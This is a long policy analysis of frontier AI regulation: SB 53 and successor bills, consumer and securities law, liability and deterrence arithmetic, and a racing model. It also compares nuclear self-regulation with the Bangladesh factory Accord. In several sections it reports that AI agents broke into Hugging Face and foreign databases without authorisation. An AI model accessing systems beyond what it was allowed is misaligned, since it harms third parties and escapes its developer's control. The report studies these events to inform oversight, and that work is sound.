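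A lower threshold would not have guaranteed a quick report either. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines also depend on what the developer knows, so poor monitoring inside the company can delay a report under any of the three laws.

Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 had been a mistake. The older bill's reporting rule supports him on this point. It would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including cases where a model acted autonomously without a user's request. The break-in would have been much more likely to qualify under that wording.

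OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, also decided that the law was too narrow. On 21 August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, described OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law.

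The change would close a gap. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with a certain amount of computing power, so it is unclear whether the law covers a model still in training. It also requires public reports only when a company releases a model. But OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly. It would leave out an agent that escaped and did damage only inside OpenAI, which outsiders would want to know about as an early warning.

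Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 1, introduced on 7 December, would go further by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, requiring companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents, and letting a state agency shut down models in an emergency. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, supports amending it. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the new bills, Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed Assembly Bill 1 as bringing SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

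By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, no penalty under it was publicly known. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex had not produced a ruling on what the Act requires. California sued over the break-in under older laws, which have no 50-casualty threshold. A company's duty to follow its own framework therefore remains untested, and the New York and Illinois versions have not yet taken effect.

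### Trust, verification and the weaker plan

The fullest defence of this kind of law came after the break-in, in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. They argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. Other governments can then learn from California's experience. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for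 a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Singer and colleagues do not consider SB 53 sufficient. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. By the time their report appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These moves show that the companies and the state recruit from the same small circle of experts, but they do not discredit the report's argument.

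The argument makes a convincing case for collecting evidence. A legislature that wrote detailed safety tests in 2025 would probably have chosen some that the models of 2026 made useless. But the law relies much more on trusting companies than on checking them. The public learned of the year's most informative incident because Hugging Face and then OpenAI disclosed it, which the reporting system did not require. The state may have learned more from the confidential summaries, but outsiders cannot tell.

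Another objection is that a company can reduce its legal duty by writing a weaker plan. Suppose a framework promises that the company "will" have outside experts test every model before release. A new model is ready, but the outside tests would take two months. The company can change "will" to "may" and release the model. If the change is material, SB 53 requires the company to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to get approval or give notice beforehand. The Act does not specify which version binds the company during those 30 days, so the company might argue that it could release the model first and publish the change afterwards. A more cautious company can promise little from the start, and OpenAI's framework under the statute is already weaker than its older voluntary one.

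Defenders of the law can answer that publicly weakening its safety plan hurts a company. The company must publish its reasons, which journalists, customers and legislators can attack, and the plan must still cover all ten subjects. A voluntary commitment guarantees less. But the damage depends on whether anyone can act on the explanation, and no official can reject it. A company can also defend the change by pointing out that its rivals' plans are no stricter.

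Minimum standards would answer the objection more directly. *S. 10456* (2026), a New York State Senate bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would require the state's new AI office to set them for companies' frameworks by July 2028. Newsom's administration also recommended baseline safety standards to California's legislature in the autumn of 2026. Under either plan, companies could still write their own frameworks, but they would no longer make the final decision on what was good enough.

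### Deceiving consumers

SB 53 leaves older laws in force, including the law against deceiving consumers, which officials can apply to safety promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, the FTC must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

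California's laws on unfair competition and false advertising apply a similar test, whether a statement is likely to deceive the public. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and the total can be large if a court counts each misleading advertisement separately. Private plaintiffs can also sue, but only if they lost money or property because of the violation.

The closest precedent is the FTC's enforcement of privacy policies. American companies have long written their own, often without any law specifying what they must promise, and the FTC treats a false statement in one as deception. In 2014, for example, it accused Snapchat of telling users that their messages would disappear when recipients had several simple ways to keep them, and Snapchat settled. A first case usually ends in an order to stop, and large fines follow only if the company breaks the order. Facebook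 agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

Vague wording can defeat a deception claim. Courts treat boasts and generalities as "puffery", on the theory that no reasonable person relies on them. "We take safety seriously" is probably puffery, whereas "outside experts tested this model before we released it" is a factual claim that an investigator can check. Promises about the future fall somewhere between the two. If a company sincerely promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind and later changes its mind, it has broken the promise but may not have deceived anyone by making it. The case for deception is much stronger if the company stops following the promise but leaves it on its website. It is hard to accuse a company of deception if it openly withdraws a pledge before acting against it, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

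Materiality can also be hard to show, because few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's threshold for biological weapons. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, but a company could contest this presumption where the danger is to the public at large rather than to the product's users. SB 53 avoids the problem with its own ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which applies whether or not anyone bought anything. The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

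Officials have only recently begun applying these laws to safety promises. The FTC's earlier AI cases mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do, such as DoNotPay's advertisements for a "robot lawyer". No court has yet decided whether a frontier developer's safety assurances can count as deception. California's November complaint, which accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions, may produce the first significant ruling on that question.

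### Misleading investors

Securities law protects people who buy and sell a company's shares. Its main anti-fraud provision, Rule 10b-5, covers private companies' shares as well as listed ones, so it applies to OpenAI. Investors who sue under it must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important, that they relied on the statement in trading, and that the deception caused them a loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, can bring a case without proving reliance or loss.

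The SEC has used these powers in a case about safety. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about its 737 MAX. According to the SEC, Boeing assured the public after the first of two fatal crashes that the aircraft was as safe as any ever flown, although it already knew that a flight-control system posed a continuing safety problem. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the findings. An AI developer that told investors its safeguards worked while its own tests showed otherwise would be exposed to similar charges.

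General statements are safer for the company here too. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim against the health insurer Cigna over statements about its commitment to integrity and its compliance policies. The court held that these statements were too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on, even though regulators later found serious compliance failures. A safety framework that uses phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" throughout would probably be treated similarly. Forecasts and plans have additional protection if the company attaches meaningful warnings.

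The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. The statutory protection for forecasts does not apply to an initial public offering, and investors who bought in the offering can sue the company over a material untruth in its registration statement without proving that it meant to mislead them. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 put its statements about safety under these rules. There seems to be no ruling yet on a frontier developer's safety promises under securities law. The SEC's early AI cases, like the FTC's, concerned exaggeration. In 2024, for instance, the SEC penalised two investment advisers for overstating their use of AI.

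Even a successful claim would protect investors from being misled, but not the public from a dangerous model. If a prospectus warns that the company will not slow down unilaterally, as Mowshowitz read Anthropic's, fraud is harder to prove but the danger is unchanged. Private damages also depend on the share price. If the price rises when a company releases a model that failed its safety tests, and doesn't fall when the truth comes out, investors have no loss to recover.

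## Working out whether liability and fines are enough to change a decision

Investors can sue over what a company told them, but a person harmed by an AI model usually wants compensation for the harm itself. Liability, the obligation to pay for harm after it happens, doesn't require a regulator, because the victim sues and a court decides. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would have a financial reason to keep its safety promises and to take precautions it never promised.

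### Liability compared with regulation

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell made the standard comparison of liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four considerations that favour one approach or the other: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party may escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

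Liability leaves safety decisions to the company, which makes sense when the company understands the danger better than an official would. AI developers know far more about their models than any government does, which is a reason to prefer liability. That reason is weaker than one might expect, given how long OpenAI took to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. Governments also know some things that developers don't, such as what foreign hackers are trying to steal, and an authority that received reports from every developer could spot a pattern that no single company would see.

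Companies' limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer regulation to liability, at least for the worst risks. A company cannot lose more than everything it owns, so liability gives it no additional reason to guard against harms larger than that. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, the harm from about 108,000 deaths would equal OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.4 trillion, and the company would be worth far less after such a disaster.

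The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit also favours regulation. A victim who doesn't know which model caused the harm cannot sue its developer. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked several targets besides Hugging Face, including foreign government databases of health information. Some victims may never learn what happened. Chatbot users are better placed to sue because their conversations leave a written record.

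Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, since courts get involved only after something goes wrong, whereas a regulator needs a budget every year. This advantage is small for frontier AI because a regulator would have only a few developers to supervise and the lawsuits are already numerous. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted 13 new complaints against the company in two days of October. Eight came from state attorneys general who accused OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Florida had already sued, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same legal claims in parallel.

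In the working-paper version of the article, Shavell (1983) concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation in important respects, while liability suits the typical accidents that courts already handle. Frontier AI falls into both groups. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in the first, while a chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice resembles an ordinary accident. In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell argued that using both tools is generally better than relying on either, because regulators make mistakes when they lack perfect information, and liability is too weak when injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

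### When breaking a promise pays

A fine for breaking a safety plan does not require anyone to have been hurt, so it avoids some of these problems. It still has to be large enough. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if

gain from the breach > chance of detection × chance of enforcement once detected × penalty.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would gain $500 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests in its safety plan. There is a 50% chance that anyone finds out and, if they do, a 40% chance that an authority successfully penalises the company, so the chance of paying a penalty is 20%. A fine of $1 million, the most that California can seek for one violation of SB 53, would have an expected cost of $200,000. The fine would have to be $2.5 billion for its expected cost to equal the company's gain.

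Fines based on turnover come closer to deterring the early release. If the company's annual turnover is $30 billion, a fine of 3%, the European Union's ceiling for developers of general-purpose models, would be $900 million. Its expected cost is $180 million, so the company still comes out $320 million ahead. Even if the authority penalised every breach it discovered, half of all breaches would go undetected, so the expected cost would be $450 million, still less than the company gains by releasing early. For the fine to deter the release, the authority would have to detect about 75% of breaches and penalise about 75% of those it detected.

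Fines are not the only cost of a breach, however. The table adds other consequences, again with invented figures.

| Consequence | Assumption | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed fine | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| Fine based on turnover | $900 million | $180 million |
| Lost reputation | Customers worth $400 million leave if the breach becomes known | $200 million |
| Damages | The release has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and victims have a 40% chance of recovering it all | $200 million |
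| Order to stop | A successful enforcer halts all the company's sales for a month, which costs $2.5 billion in turnover | $500 million |

Reputation matters here because customers can leave as soon as they hear of the breach, without waiting for a court. The reputational loss and the turnover fine together bring the expected cost to $380 million, which is still too little to deter the early release. Adding damages raises the total to $580 million, which makes the early release unprofitable.

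That result depends on the company being able to pay. Suppose instead that the release has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, and that the company could pay at most $500 billion. The expected harm to the public is now $5 billion, ten times as large as before, but the company's expected damages are still $200 million, so liability has no more effect on its decision than before.

An order to stop is powerful because it interrupts the whole business. In the example, the order alone offsets the $500 million gain, without any fine, although counting lost turnover somewhat overstates the loss because a company that sells nothing also saves on computing. An order to give back the profits from the early release would deter much less. The company would keep the $500 million four times out of five and otherwise end up where it started, so releasing early would still be worth $400 million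 on average.

Real executives do not know these probabilities, and many would hesitate to break a safety promise even if doing so were profitable. The calculation also describes deliberate breaches better than careless ones. A company that fails to monitor its agents has not weighed a gain against a fine. If its duties begin only when it discovers an incident, a penalty may even give it a reason not to look for incidents.

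### A race in which developers can sign an agreement

The $500 million gain also depends on what competitors do, so a penalty that would deter the company when it has little competition may not be enough in a race. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using a mathematical model of two developers racing to build the same technology.

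In each round of the race, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work is slower and costs more. The developers share a small market income each round, with more going to the faster one. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, or they split it if they finish together. But a developer that has worked unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

In most of their simulations, Han and colleagues made unsafe work 1.5 times as fast as safe work, set the prize at 10,000, and set the cost of working safely at 1 per round. If the chance of disaster is 60%, their formulas give the following average payoffs per round for a developer that works either safely or unsafely in every round.

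| This developer's choice | If the rival works safely | If the rival works unsafely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Whatever the rival does, this developer earns more by working unsafely. The rival faces the same choice, so both work unsafely and earn 31, although both would have earned 51 by working safely. This conflict exists when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, the danger is great enough that developers tend to choose safety by themselves. Below it, developers as a group do better by working unsafely, because they gain more from the extra speed than they lose to disasters.

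Han and colleagues then let the developers sign an agreement before the race, but it takes effect only if both sign. If a developer signs and then works unsafely, either its rival or an outside institution imposes a sanction that slows it down, but a developer that refuses to sign can work unsafely without punishment. The simulation follows a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

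An agreement without a sanction would change little, since a developer could sign it, cheat, and earn a payoff of 61 against a rival that trusted it. A strong sanction cuts the cheating developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so it is slower than a safe developer and loses the race. When rivals impose the sanction themselves, it slows them down too, and if it slows them too much, some developers still cheat.

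In the lower part of the conflict range, the most successful signatories work safely with other signatories, punish those who cheat, and work unsafely against anyone who refuses to sign, so refusing brings no advantage over them. A promise like Anthropic's original pledge to pause, which bound the company whatever its rivals did, lacks this protection.

Agreements backed by sanctions also did better than penalties for all unsafe work. When punishment was effective and punishers lost little by it, blanket penalties suppressed unsafe work even where it benefited the developers as a group. When punishers lost a lot, blanket penalties failed to stop much of the unsafe work in the conflict range. Agreements reduced both problems, and the results were similar when an institution did the punishing.

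The argument against blanket penalties is much weaker if disasters can also harm the public. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that cut corners, so unsafe work can count as the better outcome even when the chance of disaster is 30%. If each disaster also did outsiders harm equal to ten times the value of the prize, the acceptable risk would fall, by the same calculation, from about 33% to about 3%. The freedom to refuse the agreement is therefore a serious flaw for a technology that might kill people who never agreed to the race.

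Han and colleagues also assume that everyone knows what safe work is and that cheats are always caught. Developers in their model cannot sign a weak agreement or rewrite one halfway through, as a company can under SB 53. They analysed only two developers in detail. Earlier work had found similar results with more, except that the range in which developers choose safety unprompted disappears as the number of competitors grows. The model still helps show that an effective sanction must take away the cheat's lead, which an order to stop does more directly than a fine.

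### Proving negligence

The damages in the deterrence calculation depend on victims winning in court, usually by proving negligence. A plaintiff must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates. The requirement that the harm be compensable excludes some victims. In 2019, California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not claim in negligence for lost income unless they had also suffered injury or property damage. If a cyberattack closed thousands of shops for a week, many of their owners might be unable to claim for the same reason.

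American judges sometimes assess reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose an outside test costs $20 million and would halve a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The test would prevent $50 million in expected harm, so a developer that skips it is careless. But a plaintiff would have difficulty proving the 1% figure. The company holds much of the evidence, and even the company may not know how likely an accident is if that kind of accident has never happened.

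Courts also look at what other companies do. OpenAI told California that every major laboratory had identified the same problem, and in a negligence case it could repeat this to argue that its precautions were normal. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most tugs did not carry radios.

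Industry practice can help plaintiffs too. If most developers have outsiders test their models before release, one that doesn't will find it harder to argue that it was careful. A company's own safety plan may serve as evidence in the same way. This gives voluntary commitments some indirect legal force, but it also gives developers another reason to keep them vague.

### The chatbot cases

The largest group of damages claims concerns people who died or became ill after using ChatGPT. In October 2026 the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His father told KQED that the chatbot had made his son believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed the case, accuses OpenAI of negligence. By December, California's courts were handling 33 suits against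 the company together, including this one, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

In another case, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that kept her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes this as a claim that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence. The complaint says that she cut her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted in late October that no court had tested the allegation that this contributed to her death.

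Both families have to prove causation, which in California generally means showing that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. OpenAI could argue that Wan would have stopped taking the drug anyway, or that she might have had a fatal seizure while taking it. In a suicide case, a defendant can point to other pressures in the person's life and argue that the person's own decision broke the chain of causation. Transcripts help the families, because a jury can read exactly what the chatbot told each user.

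Courts have begun to let such claims go forward but have had little chance to decide them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of a mother's case against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury ruled on whether the chatbot had caused his death. A settlement can still be expensive enough to change a company's behaviour, but other developers learn less about what the law requires from a settlement than from a ruling.

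Causation would be much harder to prove after a catastrophe. Someone who built a biological weapon might have used several companies' models, textbooks and years of training. Each developer could say that the attacker would have succeeded without its model, and the survivors might have no transcript to show otherwise.

### The suits over the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in has led to at least two lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court, and neither is a claim by Hugging Face for its losses. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the earlier one on 29 September 2026. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes it would lead the whole industry to change how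 it develops models.

LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids anyone to access a computer knowingly and without permission. That law mainly lets the computer's owner or lessee sue, so LASST uses it through the Unfair Competition Law, which makes a business practice unlawful if it violates another statute. The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to show a financial loss, and LASST cites the staff and resources it says it had to divert to respond to the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but OpenAI can contest whether LASST's work qualifies.

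The word "knowingly" is another obstacle, since OpenAI learned of the attack only after it happened. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind. It points out that the company had disabled safeguards against hacking and given its agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

A California law in force since January 2026 prevents OpenAI from simply blaming its agents. Under the law, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a defendant that developed or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law still allows other defences, including arguments about causation and whether the company could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI says the suit is without merit, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

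California's own suit, filed on 16 November, has fewer problems of this kind because the attorney general does not have to show a personal loss. The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, a doctrine that lets officials act against conduct that endangers a whole community. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A single defendant would need a million violations to reach the $2.5 billion in the invented example, so the court orders the state wants matter more than the fines. It has asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Florida's attorney general went further in September and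 asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology.

By early December 2026, neither San Francisco suit had a publicly known ruling on the merits. Such cases can be slow. California cities and counties sued the makers of lead paint for public nuisance in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. A company deciding whether to release a model this month may give little weight to a judgment that could be years away.

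### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

One way to strengthen liability is to stop requiring proof of carelessness. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compared the incentives the two rules create. Economists have since concluded from this comparison that negligence encourages people to take care, but strict liability also makes them consider whether to carry on the activity at all.

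Suppose a developer completes every reasonable test and a model still has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Under negligence, the developer expects to pay nothing because it was careful. Under strict liability, its expected liability is $100 million, assuming victims can prove causation and collect, so it has a financial reason to release the model only if doing so is worth more than that. Strict liability suits frontier AI well because the most important decision is often whether to release a model or train it further, and that decision has no agreed standard of care.

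The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured consumers do not have to prove that the producer was careless, but they must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury.

Strict liability does not help when a company cannot pay. In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that when a company causes a modest accident that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe, courts should award extra damages to reflect the larger risk. For the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a court could ask how much worse the same failure might have been with a more capable model. The proposal would make companies pay for dangerous near misses while they still have money. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and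 the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm.

Weil also supports compulsory insurance. A developer would have to buy cover before it could train or release a powerful model, so victims would have someone to collect from. An insurer that expected to pay would also have reason to inspect the company and charge more for weak safeguards. The developer would then pay some of the future cost of an accident before the release, when it can still affect the decision. But if the insurer cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, both pay the same premium, and insurance may weaken the incentive to be careful.

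Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, which do not exist for AI catastrophes. One flaw in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once. Since January 2026, standard American liability policies have come with an exclusion for harm from generative AI that insurers can choose to apply, which suggests that some do not want the risk at any ordinary price.

American nuclear law offers a partial solution. It requires each plant's operator to buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, to pay into a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at roughly that amount and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further losses. A similar pool for AI would cover far larger accidents than one insurer could, and would give developers a reason to watch one another. But it would need a public authority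 to set the minimum cover and stop any developer without it from operating.

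## Comparing other industries: where self-regulation held and where it failed

American nuclear plant operators share an insurance pool and, since 1979, have paid for an institute that inspects their plants. The institute is one of the best-known examples of successful self-regulation. Clothing brands that bought from Bangladesh signed a contract that let unions take them to arbitration. The chemical industry relied on promises, with almost no penalty for breaking them. Boeing had a regulator and later an agreement with prosecutors, but neither was enough.

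### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the public and threatened every nuclear utility, including those that ran their reactors well. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They recognised that each one's conduct affected all the others, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Rees judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 study named after this predicament.

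About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including engineers on loan from other utilities. They watch operators at work and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which go beyond the legal minimum. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the visits as "intrusive" and lists chief executives' involvement first among the reasons for INPO's success. INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It shares the grades with the heads of other utilities but not with the public, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose businesses are endangered by that plant.

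Insurance also gives plant owners a financial reason to earn good grades from INPO. Federal rules require owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up their own sites after an accident. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. An operator that left INPO could therefore have trouble meeting the federal insurance requirement. None has left, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which counted 27 members.

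INPO has no statutory power, unlike FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. This mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. INPO pressed the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, to improve, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment of its management, and the chairman and president left in 1988. The plant stayed closed until 1989.

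INPO's inspections had identified the decline more than two years before the shutdown, but its criticism did not change the company's management until the NRC had closed the plant. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a member, and that a shutdown followed in one case. The NRC's oversight was not enough on its own either. In 1985, one of its inspectors saw a Peach Bottom operator dozing at the controls, but the agency charged no violation.

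Reactors became more reliable. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and none by 2000. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC tightened its rules after the accident and utilities had a strong commercial reason to keep their plants running.

Inspections by INPO and the NRC did not catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, and both bodies had inspected the plant during that time. Because INPO's grades are confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell how often it has missed a problem or failed to get one fixed.

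### A contract on factory safety in Bangladesh

A regulator always backed INPO, so its example provides little evidence about whether legal duties can work without one. The Bangladesh Accord is a better test. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of whom made clothes for foreign brands. Bangladesh had few factory inspectors, and regulators in the brands' home countries had no authority over its factories.

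Within weeks, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, agreed a five-year contract with a group of mostly European brands. About 200 brands from more than 20 countries eventually signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, according to Covington (2018), the unions' law firm. Their suppliers ran more than 1,600 factories, which employed 2.5 million workers, according to the German broadcaster DW.

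Engineers independent of the brands inspected each factory and gave it a list of repairs with deadlines. The brands promised to require the repairs, to agree to commercial terms that made the repairs affordable, and to stop buying from any factory that refused. A committee with equal numbers from the brands and the unions heard disputes. Anyone who rejected its decision could go to binding arbitration, in which private arbitrators decide a case and national courts can enforce the result.

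The inspectors found nearly 132,000 high-risk problems, according to the Financial Times' *Rana Plaza five years on* (2018). They ranged from missing fire doors and alarms to columns too weak for the building above them. Factories had fixed 77% of the problems found in the first inspections by May 2017, according to the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017), and 85% a year later, according to PBS's *5 years after the world's largest garment factory collapse*. Inspectors had also ordered the temporary evacuation of 50 factories that they considered structurally dangerous.

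In those percentages, a missing exit sign counts as much as a weak column. Hepburn (2017) found that factories had not fixed about half of the structural problems, and that many structural repairs were more than two years late. A later progress report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website put overall repairs at 81%, but only 107 factories had completed everything on their original lists.

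Even so, workers appear to have become much safer. Major accidents in garment factories fell from about 17 in 2013 to between two and five a year by 2017, according to The Nation's *6 Years After the Rana Plaza Collapse, Are Garment Workers Any Safer?*. The count covers accidents with more than five deaths or ten injuries and includes factories outside the Accord.

### What the arbitrations achieved

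In 2016 the unions brought arbitration cases against two brands. They claimed that the brands had neither made suppliers meet the repair deadlines nor agreed terms under which suppliers could afford the work, according to Just Style's *Record settlement reached in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. One brand settled in December 2017. The other settled the next month for $2.3 million, with $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 for a fund supporting workers, according to Textile World's *Global Unions Reach $2.3 Million Bangladesh Accord Settlement With Multinational Brand* (2018). The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the arbitrators closed both cases in July 2018. By then the brands had met all the settlement terms, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018).

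A private contract therefore made two multinational companies pay for safety in factories they did not own. No regulator took part, and the unions did not have to wait for an accident or prove an injury. No one has yet achieved as much with a frontier developer's safety framework.

The sums were modest, however. The $2 million came to about $13,000 per factory, enough for fire doors but probably not major structural work. The brand also kept its name out of the settlement, so it avoided most of the damage to its reputation. Because both cases settled, the arbitrators never ruled on how much a brand had to do to make repairs affordable.

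The promise to help factories pay for repairs seems to have been the hardest to enforce. Researchers interviewed factory managers for an LSE blog post and found none who had received loans or other help with repairs. Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, calculated that the prices brands paid to Bangladeshi factories had fallen by 13% since Rana Plaza. Brands could require safety improvements such as new sprinklers while negotiating down the clothing prices that were supposed to fund them.

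### The rival scheme without the same legal force

Some American companies, including Walmart and Gap, did not want the Accord's legal commitments. The Financial Times counted 29 such brands backing a separate five-year scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected factories, supervised repairs and cut off suppliers that refused them, but unions could not take its members to binding arbitration.

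On the schemes' own figures, the Accord did slightly worse than the Alliance, though one would expect it to have done better if a legal duty made the difference. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* reports that factories had fixed about 84% of problems under the Accord and 90% under the Alliance. About half of the Alliance's 666 factories had finished their repairs, according to PBS, a much higher share than the Accord had reported a few months earlier.

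Critics of the Alliance doubted its figures. They identified 175 factories that supplied members of both the Alliance and the Accord, and found that more than half still had serious faults according to the Accord's inspectors, such as unsuitable fire exits or major structural problems. The Alliance's website listed many of these factories as "on track". The Alliance disputed the findings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. "On track" can also mean that a factory is keeping to its schedule, so a factory could be "on track" and still have serious faults.

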